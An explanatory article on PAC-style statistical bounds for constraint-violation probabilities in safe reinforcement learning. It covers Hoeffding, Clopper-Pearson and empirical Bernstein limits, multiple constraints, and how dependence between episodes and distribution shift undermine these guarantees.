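# PAC guarantees on constraint violations in safe reinforcement learning, and how correlation over time and changed conditions undermine them

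## What is being guaranteed, and to whom

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act. Safe reinforcement learning adds conditions on the agent's behaviour, for example that a robot never hits a person or that a power line never carries more than its rated load. Training alone does not ensure that the agent will meet these conditions. Engineers therefore test the trained agent, count how often it breaks each condition, and use the counts to calculate an upper limit on how often it will do so in use. If the limit comes with a stated level of confidence, it is called a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee.

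### Agents, episodes and constraints

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, chooses an action, and receives a new state and a numerical reward. The state might be a robot's sensor readings or a patient's vital signs (examples from Steier, 2026, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*), and the action is then a motor command or a choice of treatment. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one complete run of $T$ steps from a starting state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions it produces.

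The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution $\rho$ of starting states, and a table of transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$: the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that this chance depends on the present state and action only, and not on how the agent got there. Once we fix a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of any particular trajectory $\tau$ is a product:

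$$\Pr(\tau) = \rho(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The policy and the environment together determine how likely each trajectory is. This makes a policy different from an image classifier, which takes whatever pictures people give it. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) stresses that a policy has no fixed distribution of inputs, because its actions shape the states that come next. On the same roads, a car that brakes late gets into more close calls than one that brakes early.

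A constrained Markov decision process adds costs. For each of $m$ constraints there is a cost function $c_i$ and a limit $d_i$, and the agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d_i .$$

The left side is the expected cumulative cost, which is the total cost of an episode averaged over all the episodes the policy might produce. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to write a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular. It is appealing largely because cost has the same mathematical form as reward, so the same algorithms can handle both.

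### Average cost and the chance of a violation

A limit on average cost is often not what people mean by safety. Suppose policy A incurs 1 unit of cost in every episode, while policy B incurs none in 99 of every 100 episodes and 100 units in the other. Both average 1 unit per episode, so both satisfy a limit of $d = 1$. If 1 unit is a scratch in the paint and 100 units is a wrecked car, most owners would care which policy the car used.

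The alternative is to limit the probability of a specified event. If an episode violates the constraint when its cost exceeds 10 units, policy A has a violation probability of 0 and policy B has 0.01. If any cost above zero counts as a violation, A's probability rises to 1 and B's stays at 0.01. The ranking depends on the event, so somebody has to decide which event matters, a decision that isn't needed when limiting the average cost.

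Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, also object that an expected-cost limit allows violations in every trajectory as long as their amount stays below the threshold. In robotics, operators tend to want a limit on the probability of a violation instead, such as the chance of hitting an obstacle during an episode. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this is not equivalent to a limit on expected cost.

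There is a bridge between the two, though it runs in one direction. Let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. Whenever there is at least one, $N$ is at least 1, and it follows that

$$\Pr(N \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[N].$$

Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps, $\mathbb{E}[N]$, below 0.01 also keeps the probability of any unsafe step below 0.01, but the converse does not hold. A policy that enters the unsafe region in 1% of episodes and stays there for 50 steps each time has $\mathbb{E}[N] = 0.5$. This is fifty times an expected-count limit of 0.01, so the limit would reject the policy even though its violation probability is exactly 0.01.

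Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, measured the effect of this conservatism on a simulated power grid with a battery, where the probability of excessive line overload had to stay below 0.15. The best policy under the probability constraint had a return of 4.464. Using an expected-cost limit strict enough to imply that constraint lowered the best return by only 0.2%, to 4.455. The methods differed more in how much data they needed. With 1,500 samples per state and action, the method that worked on the probability directly returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, while the expected-cost method returned none at any sample size tested, up to 10,000.

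### Two probabilities

From here on, a constraint is a condition that an episode either meets or violates, and $p_i$ is the true probability that a new episode violates constraint $i$. Nobody knows $p_i$. A tester runs $n$ episodes, takes the fraction that violated the constraint (the empirical violation rate $\hat p_i$), and adds a margin to get an upper limit $U_i$. The guarantee is

$$\Pr_{\text{test data}}\big(p_i \le U_i \ \text{ for every } i = 1,\dots,m\big) \ge 1-\delta .$$

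With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the test episodes, every violation probability is at or below its calculated limit.

There are two probabilities here. The inner one, $p_i$, is about future episodes, while the outer one, $\delta$, is about the possibility that the tester happened to draw an unusually well-behaved set of test episodes. The second parameter is needed because the sample is itself random and can mislead, though the lecture notes *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) note that this need can seem unnatural at first.

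Here is an example with one constraint. A tester runs 1,000 episodes, sees 10 violations, and chooses $\delta = 0.05$. Hoeffding's inequality, the standard tool for calculating the margin, gives 0.039, so the limit is $0.010 + 0.039 = 0.049$. The tester can report with 95% confidence that at most 4.9% of episodes will violate the constraint in the long run. (Any finite batch of deployed episodes will scatter around $p$, so a bad week does not by itself refute the limit.)

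The parameter $\delta$ is the largest probability that the testing procedure will report a limit below the true accident rate $p$. If a hundred teams each ran their own 1,000 episodes on this policy with $\delta = 0.05$, we should expect no more than about five of them to report a limit that is too low. This does not mean that the policy has a 5% chance of an accident. If the tester instead set $\delta$ to one in a million and used the same 1,000 episodes, the margin would grow to 0.083 and the limit to 0.093. The tester would be making a weaker claim with more confidence, but the policy's accident rate would be unchanged.

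In *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026), $\delta$ bounds the probability of issuing a false certificate, and the procedure can also decline to issue one. In one of the paper's test games, an agent had to gather an apple without another player zapping it, with a required success probability of 0.8. The agent succeeded in 81.7% of episodes, averaged over five training runs with 1,000 fresh episodes each, with a confidence interval from 0.774 to 0.860. Because the interval contains 0.8, the paper's rule leaves it undecided whether the agent meets the requirement or falls short.

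The two probabilities also matter to different people. A passenger or a patient takes part in a future episode and faces risk $p$. Whoever approves the policy based on one round of tests needs to worry about $\delta$. Violations at rate $p$ occur in scattered episodes, whereas an unlucky test sample makes the limit wrong for every episode. If 10,000 cars run the same policy, the same wrong limit applies to all of them.

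*On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) favours combining the two numbers into one, the expected probability of violation over the possible data sets, as more intuitive than the nested statement. I think this helps mainly when the data are also used to choose the solution, so that $p$ varies from one data set to the next. For a policy fixed before testing, $p$ does not depend on the test data, so averaging does not change it.

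The meaning of $\delta$ varies between papers, so anyone reusing a formula should check which probability it refers to. In Chen and colleagues' paper, $\delta$ is the allowed violation probability, so their "$(1-\delta)$-safe" policy is one with $p \le \delta$. Lu and Yi also write $\delta_i$ for the allowed violation probability and use $\zeta$ for the confidence parameter.

### Three guarantees with one name

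The term PAC goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on learning to classify. Researchers in reinforcement learning now use it for at least three different guarantees.

The guarantee considered here applies to a policy that is fixed after training. Fresh test episodes are used to bound its violation probability. Schnitzer, Jackermeier and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, assuming nothing about how the policy was trained. In "probably approximately correct", "probably" refers to the confidence $1-\delta$, and "approximately" refers to the risk that remains on new cases. The number of test episodes needed depends on the confidence and precision the tester wants, not on the number of states in the environment.

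A much stronger guarantee covers the learning period itself. In *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, Zheng and Ratliff (2020) call an algorithm $\delta$-safe if, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy it executes meets all the cost limits. Their algorithm estimates the cost of each action in each state, adds an allowance that shrinks as visits accumulate, and plans as if costs were that high. It needs a safe baseline policy to start from and assumes the transition probabilities are known.

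Without any prior knowledge, nobody can certify a policy as safe before trying it, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method does not need known transitions, but it does require a prior model with a known bound on its error and at least one policy that is safe under every environment the prior allows. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses an initial estimation phase in which violations are bounded but not zero. After that phase, with high probability, every executed policy is safe.

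In Zheng and Ratliff's definition and in Vignola and colleagues' guarantee, "safe" means that the *expected* cost is below its limit. Policy B from the example above, with its one wreck in a hundred episodes, could run throughout learning without breaking such a guarantee.

The remaining use of the term is about how much data learning takes. An algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-PAC, in Steier's definition, if with probability at least $1-\delta$ it outputs a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value after a specified number of episodes. HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Safety Constraints*, extend this to constraints: the policy must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward and exceed no cost limit by more than $\varepsilon$. For an algorithm that can sample any state and action at will, they show that

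$$\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\,|S|^2\,|A|\,T^3\,\log\frac{12(m+2)\,|S|\,|A|\,T}{\delta}$$

samples suffice, where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The number of constraints appears only inside the logarithm, which is good news for systems with many of them. The rest is less encouraging. For a toy problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps per episode and one constraint, at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula asks for about 129 billion samples. It is a worst-case figure, and an actual learner may manage with far fewer. Still, the test of a finished policy in the example above took 1,000 episodes, or 10,000 steps at this episode length.

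These promises can be combined. One of Lu and Yi's algorithms first searches for a good policy and then checks the candidate on fresh trajectories. It accepts the candidate only if the estimated violation probability plus a margin is within the allowance, and otherwise reports the case as unresolved. An accepted policy's safety certificate depends on the final check, so a poor search does not invalidate it.

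### What the test episodes must be like

Testing a finished policy requires no model of the environment or insight into the neural network, but the episodes must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Independent means that the outcome of one episode gives no information about the outcome of another. Identically distributed means that all episodes come from one distribution, which may be unknown. For the guarantee to apply in use, the deployed episodes must come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Both requirements are part of the basic assumption of PAC theory, which, as *Learning first-order definable concepts over structures of small degree* (2017) states it, is that the training examples and the new instances are drawn independently from the same unknown distribution.

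Independence can fail without anyone noticing. Suppose a robot's 1,000 test runs took place in ten sessions, and a sensor's calibration at the start of each session determined whether all of that session's runs passed or all failed. The tester then has ten independent observations rather than 1,000. Steps within a single episode are even more strongly dependent, since each state depends on the one before, which is why the counts so far have been of whole episodes.

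The guarantee assumes that test and deployed episodes come from the same distribution. A change to any factor in the product formula for $\Pr(\tau)$ can break this assumption. Further training changes $\pi$, ice on a road that was dry during testing changes $P$, and a new depot with a more awkward exit changes $\rho$. After any of these changes, $U_i$ is no longer guaranteed to bound the deployed violation rate, however small $\delta$ is.

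## Deriving the bound for one constraint

The margin of 0.039 for 1,000 test episodes comes from an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Its proof is short, and only one step requires the episodes to be independent.

This derivation is for a single constraint and a policy that stays fixed throughout testing. Let $X_j$ be 1 if test episode $j$ violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. Each $X_j$ has mean $p$, and the empirical violation rate $\hat p$ is the average of $X_1,\dots,X_n$. The tester risks getting a $\hat p$ well below $p$ by chance, so the proof bounds the probability that $\hat p \le p - \varepsilon$.

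### Hoeffding's proof

Choose any number $\lambda > 0$. The exponential function is increasing, so the shortfall reaches $\varepsilon$ exactly when its exponential reaches the corresponding level:

$$\Pr(p-\hat p\ge\varepsilon)=\Pr\Big(e^{\lambda\sum_j (p-X_j)}\ge e^{\lambda n\varepsilon}\Big).$$

Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its mean. At most a tenth of a population, for instance, can earn ten times the average income. In general, the quantity reaches a level $c$ with probability at most its mean divided by $c$. The exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials, so Markov's inequality gives

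$$\Pr(p-\hat p\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon}\;\mathbb E\Big[\prod_{j=1}^n e^{\lambda(p-X_j)}\Big].$$

Now comes the step that uses independence. It replaces the mean of the product by the product of the means:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\prod_{j=1}^n e^{\lambda(p-X_j)}\Big]=\prod_{j=1}^n\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda(p-X_j)}\big].$$

For independent episodes this is an equality, and TU Berlin's *Hoeffding's Inequality* uses the same factoring in its proof. For dependent episodes the left side can be far larger. If every episode repeated the outcome of the first, the left side would be $\mathbb E[e^{\lambda n(p-X_1)}]$, and a thousand episodes would give no more information than one. Successive steps of a single trajectory cause a milder version of this problem. The independence assumption deserves suspicion because it can seldom be checked from the data. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory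 for Classification* (Langford, 2005) derives the same bound for a classifier's error rate and describes independent sampling as the only unverifiable assumption in the model.

Each factor still depends on the unknown $p$. Hoeffding's lemma removes it. If a variable $Y$ has mean zero and always lies in an interval of width $w$, then

$$\mathbb E[e^{\lambda Y}]\le e^{\lambda^2w^2/8}.$$

To see why, let $K(\lambda)$ be the logarithm of the left side. Both $K$ and its slope are zero at $\lambda=0$. Its second derivative is the variance of $Y$ after the probability of each value $y$ is multiplied by a factor proportional to $e^{\lambda y}$. The reweighted variable still lies in the same interval of width $w$, so its variance is at most $w^2/4$. Integrating this bound twice from zero gives $K(\lambda)\le\lambda^2w^2/8$. Here $p-X_j$ is either $p$ or $p-1$, so $w=1$, and each factor is at most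 $e^{\lambda^2/8}$.

Putting the pieces together,

$$\Pr(p-\hat p\ge\varepsilon)\le e^{-\lambda n\varepsilon+n\lambda^2/8}.$$

This holds for every positive $\lambda$, so the best choice is the one that makes the right side smallest. That is $\lambda=4\varepsilon$, which gives $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ yields the result: with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the test episodes,

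$$p\le\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Some papers use $\ln(2/\delta)$ instead of $\ln(1/\delta)$ because they also bound $p$ from below and assign half of $\delta$ to each bound. Adalat and colleagues do this, so their interval for the success probability after 1,000 successes in 1,000 episodes starts at 0.957 rather than 0.961.

The developer must fix the policy before drawing the test episodes. If they tune it on those episodes, the $X_j$ are no longer independent draws with mean $p$. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) relies on this condition. Its proof fixes the learned policy and the solver settings, then draws starting states independently of training and model selection. The paper applies Hoeffding's inequality to scores between 0 and 1, one of which measures how often the controller applies the learned policy's proposals.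 The formula is the same as for yes-or-no outcomes because the inequality uses only the range of the scores.

### The price of a small margin

With $\delta=0.05$, $\ln(1/\delta)$ is about 3.0. A tester who sees no violations in 1,000 episodes gets a limit of 0.039, or 39 violations per 1,000 episodes. The margin shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so ten times as many episodes reduce it to 0.012. A margin of 0.001 takes about 1.5 million episodes, which would be 28 years of nonstop driving for one car if each episode were a ten-minute drive.

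Increasing confidence requires far fewer additional episodes than increasing precision. Lowering $\delta$ from 0.05 to one in a million multiplies the required number of episodes by 4.6, whereas cutting the margin to a tenth multiplies it by 100.

The proof requires many episodes largely because it uses Hoeffding's inequality, which is loose when violations are rare. Suppose the true violation probability is $p=0.003$. The chance of 1,000 episodes without a violation is then $0.997^{1000}$, or about 5%, so a clean record is strong evidence against this value of $p$. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the same chance only by $e^{-2\cdot1000\cdot0.003^2}$, or about 98%, so under this bound the same record is almost no evidence against it.

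The lemma is responsible for the whole of this loss. It covers the worst possible variance, 1/4, which belongs to a policy that violates the constraint in half its episodes. An event with probability 0.003 has a variance of about 0.003, some 84 times smaller, so its empirical rate scatters far less than the lemma allows for. Langford's proof keeps the exact value of each factor instead, and the bound becomes

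$$\Pr(\hat p\le q)\le e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\|p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

for any $q$ below $p$. With $q=0$ the right side is exactly $(1-p)^n$, the true probability of a clean record. Exponentiating and applying Markov's inequality therefore cost nothing in this case. Replacing $\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)$ by the smaller quantity $2(p-q)^2$ gives Hoeffding's version back.

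### The exact binomial limit

For yes-or-no outcomes there is no need for an inequality at all. The number of violations in $n$ independent episodes has a binomial distribution, and a computer can evaluate it exactly. The Clopper–Pearson limit, which dates from 1934, is the largest $p$ that would still produce $k$ or fewer violations with probability at least $\delta$, where $k$ is the number the tester saw. For $k<n$, it is the solution of

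$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom ni p^i(1-p)^{n-i}=\delta.$$

Any larger $p$ would make so good a record less likely than $\delta$.

When $k=0$, only the first term remains:

$$(1-p)^n=\delta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=1-\delta^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}n.$$

For 1,000 clean episodes and $\delta=0.05$, this gives 0.003, a thirteenth of Hoeffding's 0.039. With more data, Hoeffding's limit becomes a larger multiple of the exact one, since the exact limit falls like $1/n$ and Hoeffding's like $1/\sqrt n$. Bringing the exact limit down to 0.001 takes 2,995 episodes if none has a violation, and about 4,700 if one does.

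At 95% confidence, $n$ episodes without a violation support an upper bound of about $3/n$ on the violation probability $p$. After 100 such episodes, $p$ could still be 0.03, since a policy that violates the constraint in 3% of episodes has a 4.8% chance of completing 100 without a violation. Even 1,000 episodes cannot support a bound below about 0.003, however safe the policy is.

Langford derives Hoeffding's limit by loosening the exact one, so the exact limit is never higher. Both limits assume that episodes are independent and come from one distribution, so switching between them does not fix a test that violates this assumption.

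The zero-violation formula also appears in control engineering, in the scenario approach. An engineer samples $N$ possible situations, called scenarios, finds a design that works in all of them, and calculates how likely it is to fail in a new one. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) treats each test trajectory of a policy as a scenario. If all $N$ are safe, then with confidence $1-\beta$ a new one is unsafe with probability at most $\epsilon$, where $\beta=(1-\epsilon)^N$. Renaming $\beta$, $N$ and $\epsilon$ as $\delta$, $n$ and $p$ gives the Clopper–Pearson equation for zero violations. The paper's version for $k$ unsafe trajectories is the binomial sum above. The scenario formula generally has extra terms when the engineer tunes the design on the scenarios themselves, but a policy fixed beforehand does not need them.

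Cloete and colleagues simulated about 10,000 trajectories of a robot that had to reach a goal without entering a hazard. They chose $\beta=10^{-7}$ and obtained a limit of 0.009. With no failures, the limit would have been 0.0016, so the robot must have failed in some runs.

### Normal approximations and empirical Bernstein

The normal approximation, a common shortcut, gives badly wrong limits for rare events. It treats $\hat p$ as normally distributed and adds 1.645 estimated standard errors for 95% confidence. With no observed violations, the estimated standard error is zero, and so is the limit. With one violation in 1,000 episodes, the limit is 0.0026. If the true $p$ is 0.003, a sample of 1,000 episodes contains at most one violation about 20% of the time, so the limit is too low in about 20% of samples instead of the advertised 5%. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing policies without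 looking inside them, uses Clopper–Pearson limits for this reason.

The approximation is easier to defend when each episode or response gets a graded score. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) use Student's $t$-test to bound the average harmfulness score of a language model's responses on held-out data. They note that the bound is exact only if the sample mean is normally distributed, and offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. The approximation can be poor if nearly all the harm is in a few extreme responses, because a sample that misses them will have both a low average score and a small estimated error.

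The binomial formula does not apply to graded scores, and Hoeffding's margin ignores how much they vary. An empirical Bernstein bound sits between the two. It estimates the variance from the test data and adds a term in case the estimate is too low. In the form due to Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil, for scores between 0 and $b$ with sample mean $\bar X$ and sample variance $V$, the true mean is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

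$$\bar X+\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\delta)}n}+\frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

When the variance is small, the last term dominates. It falls like $1/n$, as the exact limit does when no violations are observed, but with a larger constant.

For 1,000 episodes with yes-or-no outcomes and $\delta=0.05$, the upper limits on $p$ compare as follows.

| Method | No violations | 10 violations | 500 violations |
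|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hoeffding | 0.039 | 0.049 | 0.539 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.009 | 0.027 | 0.552 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.526 |
| Normal approximation (no guarantee) | 0 | 0.015 | 0.526 |

At 500 violations, Hoeffding's assumption about the variance is correct, and it does better than empirical Bernstein. Most safety tests fall in the first two columns. For a single yes-or-no constraint and independent episodes, there is little reason to use anything but Clopper–Pearson. Hoeffding's formula is still used largely because it is short and easy to solve for $n$.

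### The rate in a finite number of deployed episodes

All these limits are on $p$, but an operator may care more about the deployed violation rate $R_M$, the fraction of the next $M$ episodes that violate the constraint. Even if $p$ is known exactly, $R_M$ can exceed it by chance. For example, the rate over 100 episodes is always a multiple of 0.01, so if $p=0.003$, a single violation puts the rate above $p$.

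A limit on $R_M$ therefore needs a second margin. Hoeffding's inequality works in this direction too, and the second margin has the same form as the first with $M$ in place of $n$. If each margin may fail with probability $\delta/2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R_M\le\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2M}}.$$

After 1,000 test episodes without a violation, the limit for the next 100 deployed episodes at $\delta=0.05$ is $0.043+0.136=0.179$. More testing cannot reduce the second margin, which depends only on the number of deployed episodes.

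It is possible to do somewhat better by applying the proof directly to the difference $R_M-\hat p$. UC San Diego's *MATH 281C* states Hoeffding's inequality for independent variables with different ranges, which is what this needs: each test episode can move the difference by $1/n$, and each deployed episode by $1/M$. The squared ranges add up to $1/n+1/M$, and the result is

$$R_M\le\hat p+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}2\Big(\frac1n+\frac1M\Big)}.$$

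The limit is now 0.128 for the next 100 episodes, 0.055 for the next 1,000, and 0.039 for the next million, which matches the limit on $p$ to three decimals. The difference between $p$ and the deployed rate therefore matters to the owner of one car planning 100 trips, but a manufacturer with a large fleet can almost ignore it.

Exact binomial calculations also help here. After 1,000 test episodes without a violation, the tester can allow an error probability of 0.025 for the limit on $p$ and another 0.025 for random variation in the number of violations in deployment. The limit on $p$ then becomes 0.0037, and the tester can state with 95% confidence that the next 100 episodes will contain at most two violations.

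### A certificate for the data and one for the policy

Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, calculated limits of this kind for a set of policies trained by offline reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from a fixed dataset of recorded trajectories. They used fifteen simulated tasks in which robots run, swim or steer around hazards. An episode counts as unsafe if its total cost exceeds a budget of 20 or 25, depending on the task.

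Their method first filters the data. A neural network, trained on judgments of which of two short clips looks safer, scores every recorded trajectory, and the method keeps those above a threshold. A policy then learns to imitate them. To set the threshold, a labeler marks whether each of 200 randomly drawn trajectories went over budget. With $\delta=0.1$, the procedure either certifies that at most 25% of the selected trajectories are unsafe or issues no certificate. It issued certificates on four of the fifteen tasks.

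This certificate applies to the training data, and a policy can do worse than its data. On the swimming task, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, yet the policy trained on them had an average cost of 58.9 against a budget of 20. Even policies trained only on safe trajectories had an average cost above the budget in three of twenty tasks (the fifteen and five others).

Haroon and Fleming therefore tested the finished policies too. They trained five policies per task from different random seeds, ran each for 100 episodes, and computed Clopper–Pearson upper limits at $\delta=0.1$ on the probability of exceeding the budget. Over all fifteen tasks, the limit was 0.224 for these policies, 0.627 for policies that imitated all the recorded data, and 0.243 for policies that imitated only trajectories known to be safe. The difference between 0.224 and 0.627 is far too large to be due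 to chance. The difference between 0.224 and 0.243 is small, and we cannot tell from two upper limits which policy is safer.

Each single-task limit pools 500 episodes, 100 from each of five seeds. For the simulated ant the limit was 0.005, the value that 500 episodes without a violation would give. As Haroon and Fleming point out, a pooled limit describes a policy picked at random from the five. An average violation rate of 0.0046 is consistent with four policies that never violate the constraint and one that violates it in 2.3% of episodes. At this $\delta$, 100 episodes of a single policy without a violation would also give a limit of 2.3%. Someone who deploys one particular policy should use its own 100 episodes and accept the higher limit.

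The benchmark measures safety by average cost, so they also bounded the mean, using the Maurer–Pontil empirical Bernstein inequality. An episode's cost in these tests can be as high as 1,000. With 100 episodes, the last term of the bound alone would be 71, well above either budget. They ran 2,000 fresh episodes for each policy, which lowers that term to 3.5. Hoeffding's margin for the same data would be 24, too large to certify any of the fifteen tasks. The empirical Bernstein bound certified ten of them for all five seeds.

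| Task | Budget | Average cost | Upper limit on average cost (worst seed) | Upper limit on violation probability (seeds pooled) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | 20 | 1.5 | 5.8 | 0.005 |
| Walker2d | 20 | 1.1 | 8.4 | 0.026 |
| CarGoal1 | 25 | 8.1 | 12.9 | 0.117 |
| PointGoal2 | 25 | 18.5 | 24.0 | 0.318 |
| CarButton2 | 25 | 18.4 | 26.1 | 0.248 |
| Swimmer | 20 | 59.7 | 221.3 | 0.427 |

PointGoal2's average cost is certified to be within budget, but the data are consistent with nearly a third of its episodes exceeding that budget. CarButton2 has almost the same average cost but misses certification by 1.1 units.

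The data certificate is available before anyone trains a policy, it requires no runs in the environment, and other learning algorithms can use the same selection. Testing the finished policy does require runs, which an offline method may be meant to avoid. But the test measures the behavior that matters to the people around the robot, and it catches the occasional training seed that produces a bad policy. On one navigation task, two of the five policies had average costs of 59.1 and 27.6, while the other three stayed between 4.7 and 7.3. Statistics of the training selection gave little indication of which policies would fail.

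Their simulations also show that $\delta$ is easy to misread. For the ant task, they redrew the 200 labeled trajectories 6,000 times. The procedure issued a certificate in only 25 of those draws, and all 25 certificates were wrong. The guarantee still held, because 25 errors in 6,000 attempts is far below 10%. The parameter $\delta$ limits wrong certificates as a share of all attempts, but does not directly limit their share of the certificates issued. The same is true when a tester approves only policies whose Clopper–Pearson limit is low enough. If most candidates are unsafe, most approvals may be mistakes even though each unsafe candidate had only a small chance of passing.

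## Covering many constraints and many candidate policies

A warehouse robot may have to avoid people, shelves and other robots, keep its load upright and stay below a speed limit. Suppose a tester calculates a separate upper bound on the violation probability for each of ten such constraints, using $\delta=0.05$. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 50%. The same problem arises when a tester compares many policies or repeatedly checks the results as they come in.

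### Splitting the failure budget

The usual remedy is to make each limit more reliable, so that the whole set is reliable enough. It relies on the union bound: the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances. Here event $i$ is that the limit for constraint $i$ is too low. If the tester calculates every limit with $\delta/m$ in place of $\delta$, then

$$\Pr(p_i>U_i\ \text{for at least one } i)\le\sum_{i=1}^m\Pr(p_i>U_i)\le m\cdot\frac{\delta}{m}=\delta .$$

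Putting $\delta/m$ into Hoeffding's margin gives the bound for $m$ constraints. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the test episodes,

$$p_i\le\hat p_i+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(m/\delta)}{2n}}\qquad\text{for every } i=1,\dots,m .$$

With 1,000 episodes and $\delta=0.05$, going from one constraint to ten widens the margin from 0.039 to 0.051. The same substitution of $\delta/10$ for $\delta$ works for the exact Clopper–Pearson limit.

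| Constraints | Hoeffding margin, 1,000 episodes | Episodes that keep the margin at 0.039 | Clopper–Pearson limit, no violations in 1,000 episodes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.039 | 1,000 | 0.0030 |
| 10 | 0.051 | 1,769 | 0.0053 |
| 100 | 0.062 | 2,537 | 0.0076 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 3,306 | 0.0099 |

Covering more constraints takes few extra episodes because the chance of a large sampling error falls exponentially with the number of episodes. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a limit is too low is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. To make this bound ten times smaller, the tester has to raise $2n\varepsilon^2$ by $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, whatever its current value. Each tenfold increase in the number of constraints therefore requires about 770 more episodes at this margin.

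The union bound holds no matter how the events depend on each other. For two events, the exact formula is $\Pr(A\text{ or }B)=\Pr(A)+\Pr(B)-\Pr(A\text{ and }B)$, and the bound drops the last term. A tester can therefore check all the constraints on the same episodes, even if a robot that hits a shelf usually drops its load too.

The test results can be arranged in a table with one row per episode and one column per constraint. Dividing $\delta$ by $m$ allows for any dependence between columns, but it does not correct for dependence between rows, so the episodes must still be independent.

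Dependence between constraints can make the union bound more cautious than necessary. If all ten constraints were the same condition under different names, the ten limits would fail together with probability 0.005, but the union bound would still give 0.05. If the ten failures were independent, the chance of at least one would be $1-0.995^{10}=0.049$, so the union bound would be only slightly too high.

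The shares can be unequal as long as they add up to at most $\delta$. A tester who cares most about collisions with people could give that constraint 0.04 and divide the remaining 0.01 among nine others. With 1,000 episodes, the margin for collisions would fall from 0.051 to 0.040, and the margin for each of the other nine would rise to 0.058. The tester has to fix the shares before seeing the results. Otherwise the tester could give the largest share to whichever constraint needed a smaller margin to pass, and the bound on each constraint would in effect have a 4% chance of failing.

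Published guarantees sometimes omit this step. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) criticise an earlier safety guarantee for using the same confidence parameter at several stages of inference without dividing it among them, so the overall chance that the guarantee fails could exceed the stated one.

### When a pass or a fail is enough

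A tester who only has to approve or reject a policy does not need to split $\delta$ among the constraints. Suppose each constraint has a maximum acceptable violation probability $d_i$, fixed in advance. The tester calculates each limit $U_i$ with the full $\delta$ and approves the policy only if $U_i\le d_i$ for every $i$. An unsafe policy exceeds the maximum for at least one constraint, and the probability that it passes the test for that constraint is at most $\delta$. Approval requires passing every test, so the probability of approving an unsafe policy is also at most $\delta$.

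The probability of approving an unsafe policy is therefore at most $\delta$ for any number of constraints. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection–union test. With ten constraints and 1,000 episodes, the margin is 0.039, the same as for one constraint.

This works because a single failed test blocks the approval. A tester who publishes all ten limits, or issues a separate certificate for each constraint that passes, has ten chances to make a false statement and so needs the split.

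### The chance of any violation

The union bound has a second use, which is easy to confuse with the first. An operator may want to know the probability $p_{\text{any}}$ that an episode violates at least one constraint. Applied to the violations themselves, the union bound gives

$$p_{\text{any}}\le p_1+p_2+\dots+p_m .$$

Here the bound no longer grows logarithmically with the number of constraints, because the violation probabilities themselves are added. Suppose a tester sees each of ten constraints violated in 10 of 1,000 episodes. Each Hoeffding limit is $0.010+0.051=0.061$, and their sum is more than 0.6.

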